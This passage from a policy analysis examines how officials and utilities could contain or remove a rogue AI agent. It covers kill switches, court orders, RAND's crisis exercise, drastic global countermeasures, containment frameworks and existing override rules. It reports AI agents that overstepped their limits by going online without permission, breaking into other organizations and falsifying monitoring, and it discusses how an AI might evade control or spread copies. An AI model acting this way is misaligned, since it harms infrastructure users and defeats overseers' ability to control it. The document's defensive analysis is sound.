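Critics also think that a mandatory kill switch could create a new danger. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, compares it to a 1990s plan to put a chip with built-in government access into communications equipment, and argues that such a back door would threaten critical infrastructure. Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) also opposes giving the government kill-switch authority. O'Grady's concern is reasonable, because an intruder who gained control of a model's kill switch could disrupt every water company that depended on the model at once. The concern applies less to a breaker that staff operate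 by hand in the data center, because it adds no new way in over the network.

### Would companies and courts act in time?

The main reply to the white paper is that force may be unnecessary, because a company whose AI is breaking into hospitals has strong reasons to turn it off, including its legal liability and its reputation. OpenAI stopped its own tests in July 2026 without being ordered to, and has since built a system for halting its models quickly. Axios describes other companies that are building layered defenses to detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they use.

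OpenAI's response is also a warning, because the company let a test continue after the alert on June 27 and took weeks to understand what was happening. Once it understood, it cooperated fully. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI and human extinction, makes a stronger criticism. It argues that companies are reluctant to switch off their sources of revenue and have found reasons to dismiss each warning sign so far.

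Both sides are mostly talking about developers. A colocation company has less to lose, since it would give up one tenant's rent and not its main product. It might hesitate because of its contract with the tenant, but a court order would give it a legal reason to act. So the operator in the paper's example would probably cooperate if someone showed it convincing evidence, though no public case has tested this with an AI.

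Courts can also move faster than the paper's summary suggests. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. In February 2010, at Microsoft's request, a federal court in Virginia used such an order to cut off 277 internet domains behind Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, without warning the people running it.

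That precedent is limited because Microsoft had investigated the network beforehand and knew which domains to name. Cutting off domains is also simpler than stopping machines in a building full of other companies' equipment. To stop an AI, officials would need a legal claim, evidence that a judge could follow and the right address. In the paper's example, the agent has falsified the firm's own monitoring, so officials would have to get that evidence from the organizations whose systems the agent had entered.

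The longest delay may therefore come before anyone goes to court. OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents were back online, and a judge who signed an order within an hour would have done little to shorten that delay. Colgan and colleagues are right that officials cannot count on a fast lawful shutdown, but their argument is weaker when prosecutors have drafted the papers in advance, operators know whom to call, and the order covers the generators.

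### How capable the AI would have to be

Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting power probably would not stop an AI that can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and order the cut. They note that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Their analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. It also covers only US domestic authority, so it leaves out models running abroad and the kind of worldwide measures RAND has studied.

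This leaves a fairly narrow range of cases in which cutting power would help. The AI has to be able to defeat monitoring and attempts to revoke its credentials or shut down the model, but unable to copy itself outside the data center. The paper argues that an adversarial AI would try to arrange several failures at once. If so, the range is narrower still, because an AI that could do this would have good reason to prepare a copy somewhere else first.

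Cutting power to the data center would probably still stop some agents that have broken into critical infrastructure, since entering a computer is much easier than running an advanced model on it. An agent could hold accounts at hundreds of hospitals and utilities and find no machine at any of them powerful enough to run its model. It would then still depend on the data center, and switching that off would stop it from giving further commands. This protection would be weaker if models needed less hardware or if the agent had money to rent computers under another name.

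Speed matters more than legal authority here. A court order that takes a week might stop a program that had no plans to move, such as one that kept doing its job after the firm lost track of it, but an agent that saw the court case as a threat would have that week to prepare. Officials might therefore want to cut the network connections before the power, even if some paths remained open.

### What a power cut leaves undone

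Suppose that the operator switches everything off and no copy exists elsewhere. The agent has stopped running, but the other parts of removal remain.

Cutting the power leaves the model on the data center's storage, which keeps its contents without electricity. If someone restores power before staff have removed or erased that storage, the agent may restart along with the building's other systems. Erasing the storage immediately would destroy evidence, as the factory reset at the Polish heating plant did, so investigators would first want a copy that nobody could run.

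Cutting the power also leaves the agent's accounts in place. In the paper's example, they are spread across a few hundred organizations, and no complete list exists. Each organization would have to search its own systems for accounts and changed settings, and any simple program the agent had left behind would keep running. Another AI or a criminal could use the agent's credentials, much as a different OpenAI model used key material that earlier agents had left behind.

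Cutting the power would also disrupt services that rely on the AI or on anything else in the building. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks. A power cut would affect all the AI's users at once. If ten water companies bought the same service, all ten would need their fallback in the same hour and could not easily lend each other staff.

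The harm to a utility from cutting the power would depend on what it used the AI for. Losing a forecast would be a nuisance, but a utility that had let an agent adjust its set points would need people at the controls almost immediately, and they would have to check what the agent had last changed. Officials deciding whether to cut the power would want to know which utilities were in that position. Most utilities could not tell them unless they had already asked their vendors which data centers their services depend on.

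## RAND's crisis exercise and its last-resort options against a rogue AI

Cutting the power to one data center would not stop an AI that was already running in many places. Two RAND publications address this case. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a fictional attack by AI agents on robots, water systems and power systems. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assesses three drastic measures against an AI that has spread worldwide and finds none of them reliable. Both publications consider hypothetical events and are useful mainly for showing what officials would lack in such a crisis and how badly the strongest countermeasures would damage the infrastructure people were trying to save.

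### The exercise

The Robot Insurgency exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants work through a two-part scenario set in the near future, assuming that politics and technical weaknesses are much as they are today.

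In the first part, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. Participants discuss who might have done it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

The second part is set a week later. Participants learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread through equipment worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate. This scenario would count as loss of control under all five definitions compared earlier, including RAND's.

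RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with small changes to the story and the options between runs.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

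Analysts from RAND and other research organizations made up two thirds of the 50 participants, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. Smith and colleagues invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. They do not mention the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or any company that runs a power or water system, so the exercise may not have included the people who would know what a utility can safely switch off.

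### Where the groups got stuck

Participants wanted different responses depending on who they thought was responsible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so participants in every run called for investment in tracing AI attacks quickly.

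This part of the story is realistic, because in July 2026 Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had broken in but not whose they were. It learned this when OpenAI called, nine days after the agents first took its secrets. Participants in the exercise mostly imagined a government team that would analyze the attacking AI, perhaps in partnership with AI companies. The July case suggests that the developer's records may be the quickest source of information about the AI, at least when it is still running on the developer's computers.

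Participants thought it sensible, whoever was behind the attack, to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the AI might have infected but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which machines existed and who had made them, and many manufacturers are abroad. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an AI that controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch. Two groups worried about the effects of such switches on security and civil rights.

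Participants also wanted to take the most vulnerable infrastructure offline before the AI reached it, but they had no list of it, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of 16 critical sectors. Categories as broad as "energy" or "water" give little help in deciding which pumping station to disconnect. Smith and colleagues don't consistently distinguish isolating equipment from switching it off. The difference matters because a pumping station cut off from outside networks can often keep running on local controls, while one that has been switched off supplies no water.

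In the second part, all the groups thought the AI had probably compromised critical infrastructure so heavily that operators might not easily recover it. They wanted backups they could use to reset the infrastructure. One group added that the AI would probably have compromised telecommunications too, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to talk to companies and allies.

Even if the phones work, there may be nobody with the authority to direct the response. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* notes that CISA is the national coordinator in a cyber emergency but lacks clear power to direct other agencies. Private companies own most American infrastructure and usually have no duty to cooperate. CSIS proposes a physical operations center where agencies could work together in person if digital communications failed.

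All four groups considered international cooperation vital once they knew they faced a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel to China that both sides had set up beforehand. China may be receptive. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This shows official concern about AI emergencies, but the plan is domestic and does not set up a channel to Washington.

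European officials had similar trouble in a later exercise. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the fictional crisis, criminals used an AI model for cyberattacks, so the scenario was misuse rather than loss of control. Participants still found international negotiations too slow, and they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was.

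The American groups also disagreed about whether the public could help. In two runs, some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, but others objected that people might wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

### What four runs of a written story can show

Some of the findings follow from how RAND wrote the scenario. Attribution unsurprisingly became a central concern, because RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first part and invited participants to discuss it. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but RAND had already told them that the AI had spread worldwide.

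The exercise also could not test whether any decision would have worked. It moved on to its second part regardless of what participants had recommended in the first. Nobody simulated a power grid or a water plant, no team played the AI, and the scenario ended before anyone had to remove the agents or restore a service.

Agreement between the runs is better evidence, because the groups were quite different. The third group consisted mostly of junior analysts and the fourth entirely of current or former officials, yet both wanted a way to shut down particular machines and doubted that the government had one. But there were only four runs, and a concern that arose in half of all such groups would still come up in all four about 6% of the time. RAND's analysts also decided from the notes which concerns counted as key issues.

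Later exercises in the series are larger. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines 26 runs. RAND has now run hundreds of these simulations. More runs give a better idea of how common a concern is, but no better evidence of whether a countermeasure would work. Smith and colleagues proposed a more useful step, which is to give some groups a capability that earlier groups had asked for, such as quick attribution, and see whether their decisions change.

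Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, says its purpose is preparedness, not prediction, but the two can be confused. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that AI companies were themselves rehearsing the aftermath of a disaster. Lawson (2026) responded in *The Day After 2* that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat, and that cyber policy has assumed for decades that the public will panic. Lawson's criticism, though limited, seems right. The Robot Insurgency exercise doesn't show how likely such an attack is, and when two groups worried about public panic, no members of the public were present to disagree.

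### Vermeer's three options

In the second part of the exercise, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, one of the researchers behind the exercise, examines the extreme end of that range.

Vermeer considers only an AI that is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the continuity of the US government. The paper covers measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach. It excludes local measures, such as shutting down a single site, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though Vermeer expects both to be important in practice.

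One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to destroy the electronics the AI depends on. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse toward the ground, creating high voltages in wires. The pulse may be too weak inside buildings to work. Metal siding without windows weakens it tenfold, and Vermeer thinks the design of large computing facilities may make them especially well protected. The only practical way to find out is to set off a weapon. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions.

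The damage to the power grid is more predictable than the damage to the AI, because long cables pick up more of the pulse than short ones and transmission lines are very long. Data centers might lose grid power but keep running on generators, while homes and water systems had no electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

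A worldwide internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and the exchange points where networks meet. The main obstacle is the internet's many alternative paths. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private links, and many of them are outside the United States. A capable AI might find routes that people had missed.

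People also rely on the internet for many services, including industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control. Shutting down the internet would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without being online.

The remaining option is to send specialized AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing capacity that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work and less destructive than the other options, but they are speculative. A hunter would probably need a lot of independence to defeat an unconstrained opponent, which would make it harder to control. Its owners could give it whole data centers to run on, which might be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power.

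The hacking ability that such tools need looks less speculative after the July 2026 incident than it did when Vermeer wrote. The incident also makes the problem of control look more serious, because OpenAI's agents went far beyond their assigned task. Infrastructure is especially at risk because industrial controllers depend on tight timing. A tool that used up their processing capacity could interrupt a water or power system, even one that the rogue AI had left alone.

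Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by sending AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to stop whatever survived, with nuclear weapons as a last resort. Once the internet was down, the people who had released the tools might be unable to order them to stop, a drawback the paper does not discuss.

The paper's conclusion that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable seems well founded for the case it examines. But the conclusion is partly a result of the criteria, since few good measures could be sudden, worldwide and carried out by a single country. Vermeer accepts this and argues that coordination before a crisis would make other responses possible, including local and national ones that do less damage.

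### Detection, escalation and containment plans

RAND's July 2025 emergency report deals with that earlier stage. Somani and colleagues found gaps in how people would detect a loss of control, decide it was an emergency and contain it.

Detecting loss of control depends mainly on tests that developers run before releasing a model and on their monitoring afterward, with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognizing it. They also recommend better tests, more information sharing, and tracking of computing resources.

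RAND's researchers found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practice them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. They also want protection for employees who raise concerns.

Containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare fast, flexible measures and to do more research on containing an AI. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls remain essential but may not be enough.

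The July 2026 incident supports most of this advice. Staff at OpenAI saw an alert on June 27 and let the test continue, and a threshold agreed in advance might have prevented this. OpenAI later set such a threshold for itself with its 30-minute rule for alerts. Governments seem to be further behind. Officials in the European exercise spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and asked for triggers agreed in advance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed warning levels that could be a starting point, but these describe the general level of risk rather than what to do in a particular case.

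The main recommendations are for developers, researchers and governments, so utilities would have to adapt them. A water company could decide, for example, that its staff will disconnect an AI agent if it twice reverses an operator's command, without waiting to learn why. This would cause very little disruption compared with any option in Vermeer's paper, but it would help only while the staff could still disconnect the agent.

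### Matching the response to the incident

In a framework published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher tries to connect these modest preparations to the extreme measures. He reviewed Vermeer's paper before it was published and builds on it, so his framework is not fully independent of RAND's work.

The framework starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's distinction between recovery that is extremely costly and recovery that is impossible. Where recovery would be impossible, Gruetzemacher wants people to change systems beforehand so that the situation either cannot arise or becomes recoverable. One of his examples is to build a hardware check into robots that stops them from working unless they regularly receive authorization from equipment that people control.

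Gruetzemacher would contain an AI by targeting what it needs to keep operating. He lists data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution, roughly in order of how much targeting them would harm people, starting with the least. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they restrict.

| Class | Against an AI that works against people | Against an accidental loss of control |
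|---|---|---|
| 0: local measures, up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools sent against it | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, separation of national networks, emergency limits on computing |
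| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection of infrastructure across borders |

The July 2026 incident would have needed only Class 0 measures, because OpenAI could stop the agents itself. Shutting down the machines in the Robot Insurgency story would be a Class 1 measure.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher favors automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. These act faster than people can and are easy to reset. Against an AI that adapts, he prefers steps that officials authorize one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could shut down a country's power.

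He also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect by default if something has tampered with it. That is a good rule for an AI's connection to the equipment, but shutting down the equipment itself by default could be dangerous. An uncontrolled shutdown damaged the furnace at the German steel mill, so a plant would need local controls that could take over the moment the AI lost access.

Containment has to come before neutralization because it is faster, and it has to stay in place until neutralization is complete. An AI might leave dormant copies that restart when the networks return, or persuade someone to release it. After an accident, neutralization could simply mean disabling whatever allowed several AI systems to trigger each other. With an adversary, the surest method may be to replace all the affected computers and networks, though Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this except after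 an enormous disaster.

Vermeer's example sends in hunter/killer AI first, but Gruetzemacher thinks it would be more useful after containment, because it does not immediately cut off anything the rogue AI needs. His order seems better for limiting the damage. However, a tool that spreads through networks would have trouble reaching its targets once those networks were down, so staff might have to install it by hand.

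The framework's largest gap is that it leaves out detection and verification. Gruetzemacher requires very high confidence before officials shut down the power supply, but he admits that such confidence may be hard to get quickly. Participants in the RAND exercise were unsure for a week who was attacking. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that he says little about international coordination, without which no country could contain an AI running in several others.

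### When people need the same systems

People depend on most of the infrastructure that Gruetzemacher would target. He warns that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Vermeer similarly argues that a pulse attack makes sense only if it reduces the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduces people's ability to respond.

That condition is hard to meet, because an AI can wait out a shutdown much more easily than people can. A copy of a model on a storage drive needs no electricity, while a city without water is in serious trouble within days. The shutdown harms people more the longer they take to neutralize the AI, and they need computers, communications and electricity to search for it.

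Gruetzemacher suggests that such a step is justified when the incident would do at least about as much damage as the containment measure. The Centre for the Governance of AI estimates that a major blackout affecting 100 million people for a week would cost $100 billion. At that rate, a week without power for all 340 million Americans would cost roughly $340 billion, and probably more, since the harm would grow as supplies ran out. The threshold for a national shutdown would therefore be in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

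Read literally, this rule would require officials to wait until the AI had already done that much damage. The shutdown would then add to losses that nothing could undo. It would make more sense to compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the harm it would prevent, as Gruetzemacher does elsewhere when he writes that the threat must exceed the near-certain harm from acting. But nobody can measure the harm an AI has yet to do, so officials would have to judge its abilities and aims, and participants in the RAND exercise had no good way to do that.

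The conflict is easier to reduce beforehand than to resolve in a crisis. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and power systems for a shutdown, so that it would harm fewer people and leaders would be more willing to order it. These preparations would also help in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack, so even people who doubt that an AI will ever seize infrastructure have reason to consider them. He adds that they could deter an AI from trying, but this is much more speculative because it assumes that the AI weighs its chances and knows how well people have prepared.

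One of his proposed safeguards against an AI could also slow recovery from a blackout. He wants every large power plant and distribution system to have a physical shutdown that no one can bypass through a network, and to require two people to authenticate in person before a restart, so that an AI could not restart it remotely. But after a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal, operators would need two authorized people at each black-start plant before they could begin restoring power, possibly while phones and traffic lights were out.

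## Rules that require override, isolation and manual operation

The shutdowns that Vermeer and Gruetzemacher discuss are proposals for a crisis nobody has faced. Existing rules call for much smaller measures, such as a stop button, a second control room or a plan for running a plant by hand. The five most relevant are guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and its partners, the CI Fortify guidance on isolating vital systems, the EU AI Act, a North American standard on losing a control center, and a California law on reporting AI incidents. Only the North American standard combines a legal duty with a time limit and a compulsory test, and it does not mention AI.

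### Bypassing or replacing the AI

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners say that "humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning physical safety. A utility that lets an AI adjust its pumps would therefore still be responsible for what the pumps do.

The agencies ask for fail-safe design, with a way to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should decide in advance when to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a set level of performance or safety. They should also list every AI component and everything that relies on it. If a water company's pump schedule depends on an AI forecast, staff who switch off the forecast need to know that the schedule will stop updating.

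Staff can do some of the suggested checks without the AI's help. They can compare its output with readings from a separate sensor or with their own observations, for instance by checking the water level on a gauge on the side of the tank.

The guidance sets no time limit for reverting. It recommends testing an AI before deployment, first on dedicated test equipment and then on more realistic systems, but it gives no schedule for rehearsing the AI's removal. It is also voluntary, so nobody checks whether a utility has followed it.

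### Three months in isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (October 13, 2025) asks operators to be able to isolate vital systems from outside connections for three months while keeping critical services running. It also asks them to be able to rebuild those systems completely and "rapidly", but the agency gives no figure in hours or days.

CISA issued its own CI Fortify guidance in May 2026, which Cybersecurity Dive reports refers to operating in isolation "for weeks to months." In July, the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and UK agencies, CISA and the FBI issued more detailed advice, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*.

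Three months may sound excessive, but the Ukrainian power companies were still working under constraints 75 days after the 2015 attack.

Small, unnoticed dependencies can make isolation fail. A plant may rely on the office network to check passwords, set clocks or store backups, so cutting the connection could lock out its own staff. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (July 2026) advises operators to find and remove such dependencies beforehand. It also advises them to set a service target for their most important customers, such as a number of megawatts or gallons a day, and to keep a paper copy of the isolation plan.

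The advice includes a five-step plan for a fictional power transmission company, which would choose the trigger for each step in advance. It does not discuss removing an AI, but the steps show roughly when different kinds of AI would lose contact with the equipment.

| Step | What staff cut off | AI that would lose contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | An agent that logs in from outside by the same route |
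| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | An agent on an office computer |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | A cloud service that exchanges data with the plant |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other organizations' OT | An AI in some neighboring control systems |
| 5 | All remaining outside links | Any other AI outside the vital systems |

An AI built into a controller would still be connected to the equipment after all five steps. To remove it, staff would have to disable it or rebuild the controller. The 2025 guidance calls for offline, tested, known-good copies of firmware and settings, and for spare equipment that crews can reach quickly. But if the manufacturer supplies the AI as part of the firmware, the known-good copy will contain it too. The utility would need a version of the firmware without the AI, and would need to know that the controller works with that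 version.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that operators periodically test isolating all vital systems at once, because testing only some could miss dependencies. Once the systems are isolated, operators should keep checking that no connection has reappeared, partly by trying to reach one side from the other. They should treat any telephone or data company's lines as potentially hostile. The agency accepts that full physical isolation may not be feasible for operators with widely scattered sites, and says they can use strong encryption on shared lines instead.

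The July document often uses the word "must," but explains that this means best practice and refers operators to their own country's laws for binding duties.

### A stop function for some infrastructure AI

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, although this duty covers few of the AI systems that utilities use. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into service) must build in oversight measures or identify ones for the organization using the system to carry out.

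Article 14 sets no time limit for halting the system and does not require anyone to rehearse stopping it. It also leaves a problem for infrastructure, because the AI can halt safely while the equipment is in an unsafe position. If an AI stops while a tank's inlet valve is open, the water keeps rising until another control closes the valve. To make the stop function useful, the provider would have to design what the valve does when the AI stops.

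The duty applies to AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system used solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

This definition would cover an AI that shuts off a pump to prevent an accident, but probably not a demand forecast. An agent that adjusts set points to save electricity is harder to classify, because it has no safety purpose but could interrupt a town's water if it failed. Whether its provider must include a stop function would depend on how dangerous that failure would be. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the Commission's draft guidelines on the subject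 "a narrow gateway" to high-risk status.

The 2026 amendments also postponed the duty for these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private utility could therefore install an AI in November 2027 and run it for many years without the stop function the act requires, as long as the design did not change significantly.

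### Two hours to a backup control center

In North America, NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008-2) requires a plan for keeping the grid running after the loss of a main control center. It binds the organizations that run transmission lines, balance supply and demand, or oversee reliability across a region. The plan must bring backup control fully into use within two hours of the loss.

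Each organization must test its plan every year, measure how long the move takes and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. It does the testing itself and keeps records for auditors. In the United States, NERC and its regional bodies enforce the standard, and the federal energy regulator FERC can too. The standard treats a test that lasted an hour and three quarters as a minor violation and failure to hold any test as a severe one.

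This is the best-tested of the five fallbacks, but the test only covers a move between two control centers that both have computers. It doesn't require anyone to drive to a substation or close a breaker by hand. The test also lasts two hours, which is too short to include a shift change or a generator refueling. The Australian guidance proposes three months of isolation, which is about 1,100 times as long.

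Two of the standard's requirements could conflict if the problem were an AI. The main and backup systems must not depend on each other, which helps. But operators must also have a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main center, and that process could copy an AI's software or unwanted settings into the backup. The standard does not require a third system while one of the two is unavailable. If the same AI were running in both, staff might have no working fallback even though the company had complied.

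The standard does not apply to water companies or to companies that only distribute electricity locally, as the three companies attacked in Ukraine did.

### Reporting deadlines in California

California's SB 53 regulates the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The state enacted it on September 29, 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and can face civil penalties for violations. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

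Loss of control counts as such an incident, but summaries of the law differ on how much harm has to follow. ZwillGen includes model behavior that creates a material risk. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* refers to harms that result from losing control of an agent. The statute is closer to the narrower reading, since it covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not be reportable as a loss of control, though it might be on another ground.

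The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and discovery can be the slow part, as it was for OpenAI in July 2026.

Every three months, large developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents for the large developers it covers.

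Neither law requires a utility to report that it cannot remove an AI. The developer might not know about the problem either, particularly if another company had modified the model and was running it on its own computers, as in the scenario from Brown University.

The table compares the five.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What must be possible | How quickly | Required test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners on AI in OT | Nobody (voluntary) | Revert to ordinary automation or manual operation; bypass or replace the AI | No limit | None |
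| CI Fortify | Nobody (voluntary) | Run in isolation for three months; rebuild vital systems | "Rapidly," for rebuilding | None, but the agencies recommend periodic tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Override the AI and stop it in a safe state | No limit | No drill |
| NERC EOP-008-2 | Organizations that run the high-voltage grid | Move to a backup control center | Two hours | Yearly, by the operator |
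| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, sometimes 24 hours | No drill |

### Limiting context, affordances and permissions

All of these rules except SB 53 deal mainly with what people can do once something has gone wrong. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose restricting beforehand how much an AI could do if it malfunctioned or pursued the wrong goal. They recommend limiting its deployment context (where and for what purpose people use it), its affordances (what it can reach) and its permissions (what people allow it to do). The main advantage is that a utility can set these limits today, without first finding out what the model can do or is inclined to do.

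For example, a utility could deploy an assistant that reads grid data and drafts switching instructions, which tell control-room staff which breakers to open and in what order. The utility could restrict the assistant tightly or loosely.

| | Tight limits | Loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Plans maintenance several days ahead | Advises staff during emergencies |
| Affordances | Receives a one-way copy of grid data and has no route to the breakers or the internet | Has an account in the control system |
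| Permissions | Drafts instructions, which a person checks and enters | Carries out routine switching alone |

Affordances deserve the most attention because a permission is only a rule, which an AI may break. OpenAI's agents had no permission to go online, but they found a route. If the grid assistant has no connection to the breakers, its willingness to follow the rules matters much less.

With tight limits, removing the assistant would be fairly simple. Staff would cut the data feed, delete the program and go back to writing the instructions themselves. If the limits had held, they would not need to search the control system for accounts it had created. They would still have to review any drafts they had already accepted.

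The assistant could still do harm through the people who use it, like the tired operator in the scenario from Thapa and colleagues. An independent check would help, such as a second person testing the instructions on a grid simulation that the assistant cannot change.

Tight limits also have a drawback, because staff who are barred from consulting the assistant in an emergency lose its help when they are busiest. The utility will probably face pressure to loosen the limits, one convenient exception at a time. It could treat each exception as a new deployment and repeat its removal test before approving it.

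### Can a person take over?

Most of these arrangements depend on a person being able to take over, which requires both skill and time.

CISA warns that staff who rely too much on an AI may miss a danger that the AI has missed. Its warning that reliance on AI can erode manual skills is also plausible, but it gives no figures on how quickly they fade. The quick recovery in Ukraine does not show how much practice is enough either, so the evidence supports holding drills but is little help in deciding how often to hold them.

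A reliable AI may be harder to supervise than a poor one, because people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to help people stay aware of this tendency, but knowing about it may not help much. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

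Even skilled staff may have too little time to respond. CISA notes that when an AI directly influences equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, while NERC allows two hours for moving to a backup control center.

The time available to take over by hand depends on the service. Suppose a tank holds 4 meters of water, an AI has shut the inlet valve, and customers draw the level down by 0.4 meters an hour. The tank will be empty in 10 hours. If staff notice after one hour, take another to decide what to do, and need two more to drive out and open the valve by hand, they finish with six hours to spare. If a false reading hides the problem for seven hours, the same response opens the valve just as the tank runs empty. Better detection would help this utility more than a faster crew. A power grid stores very little energy by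 comparison, so no crew could arrive in time.

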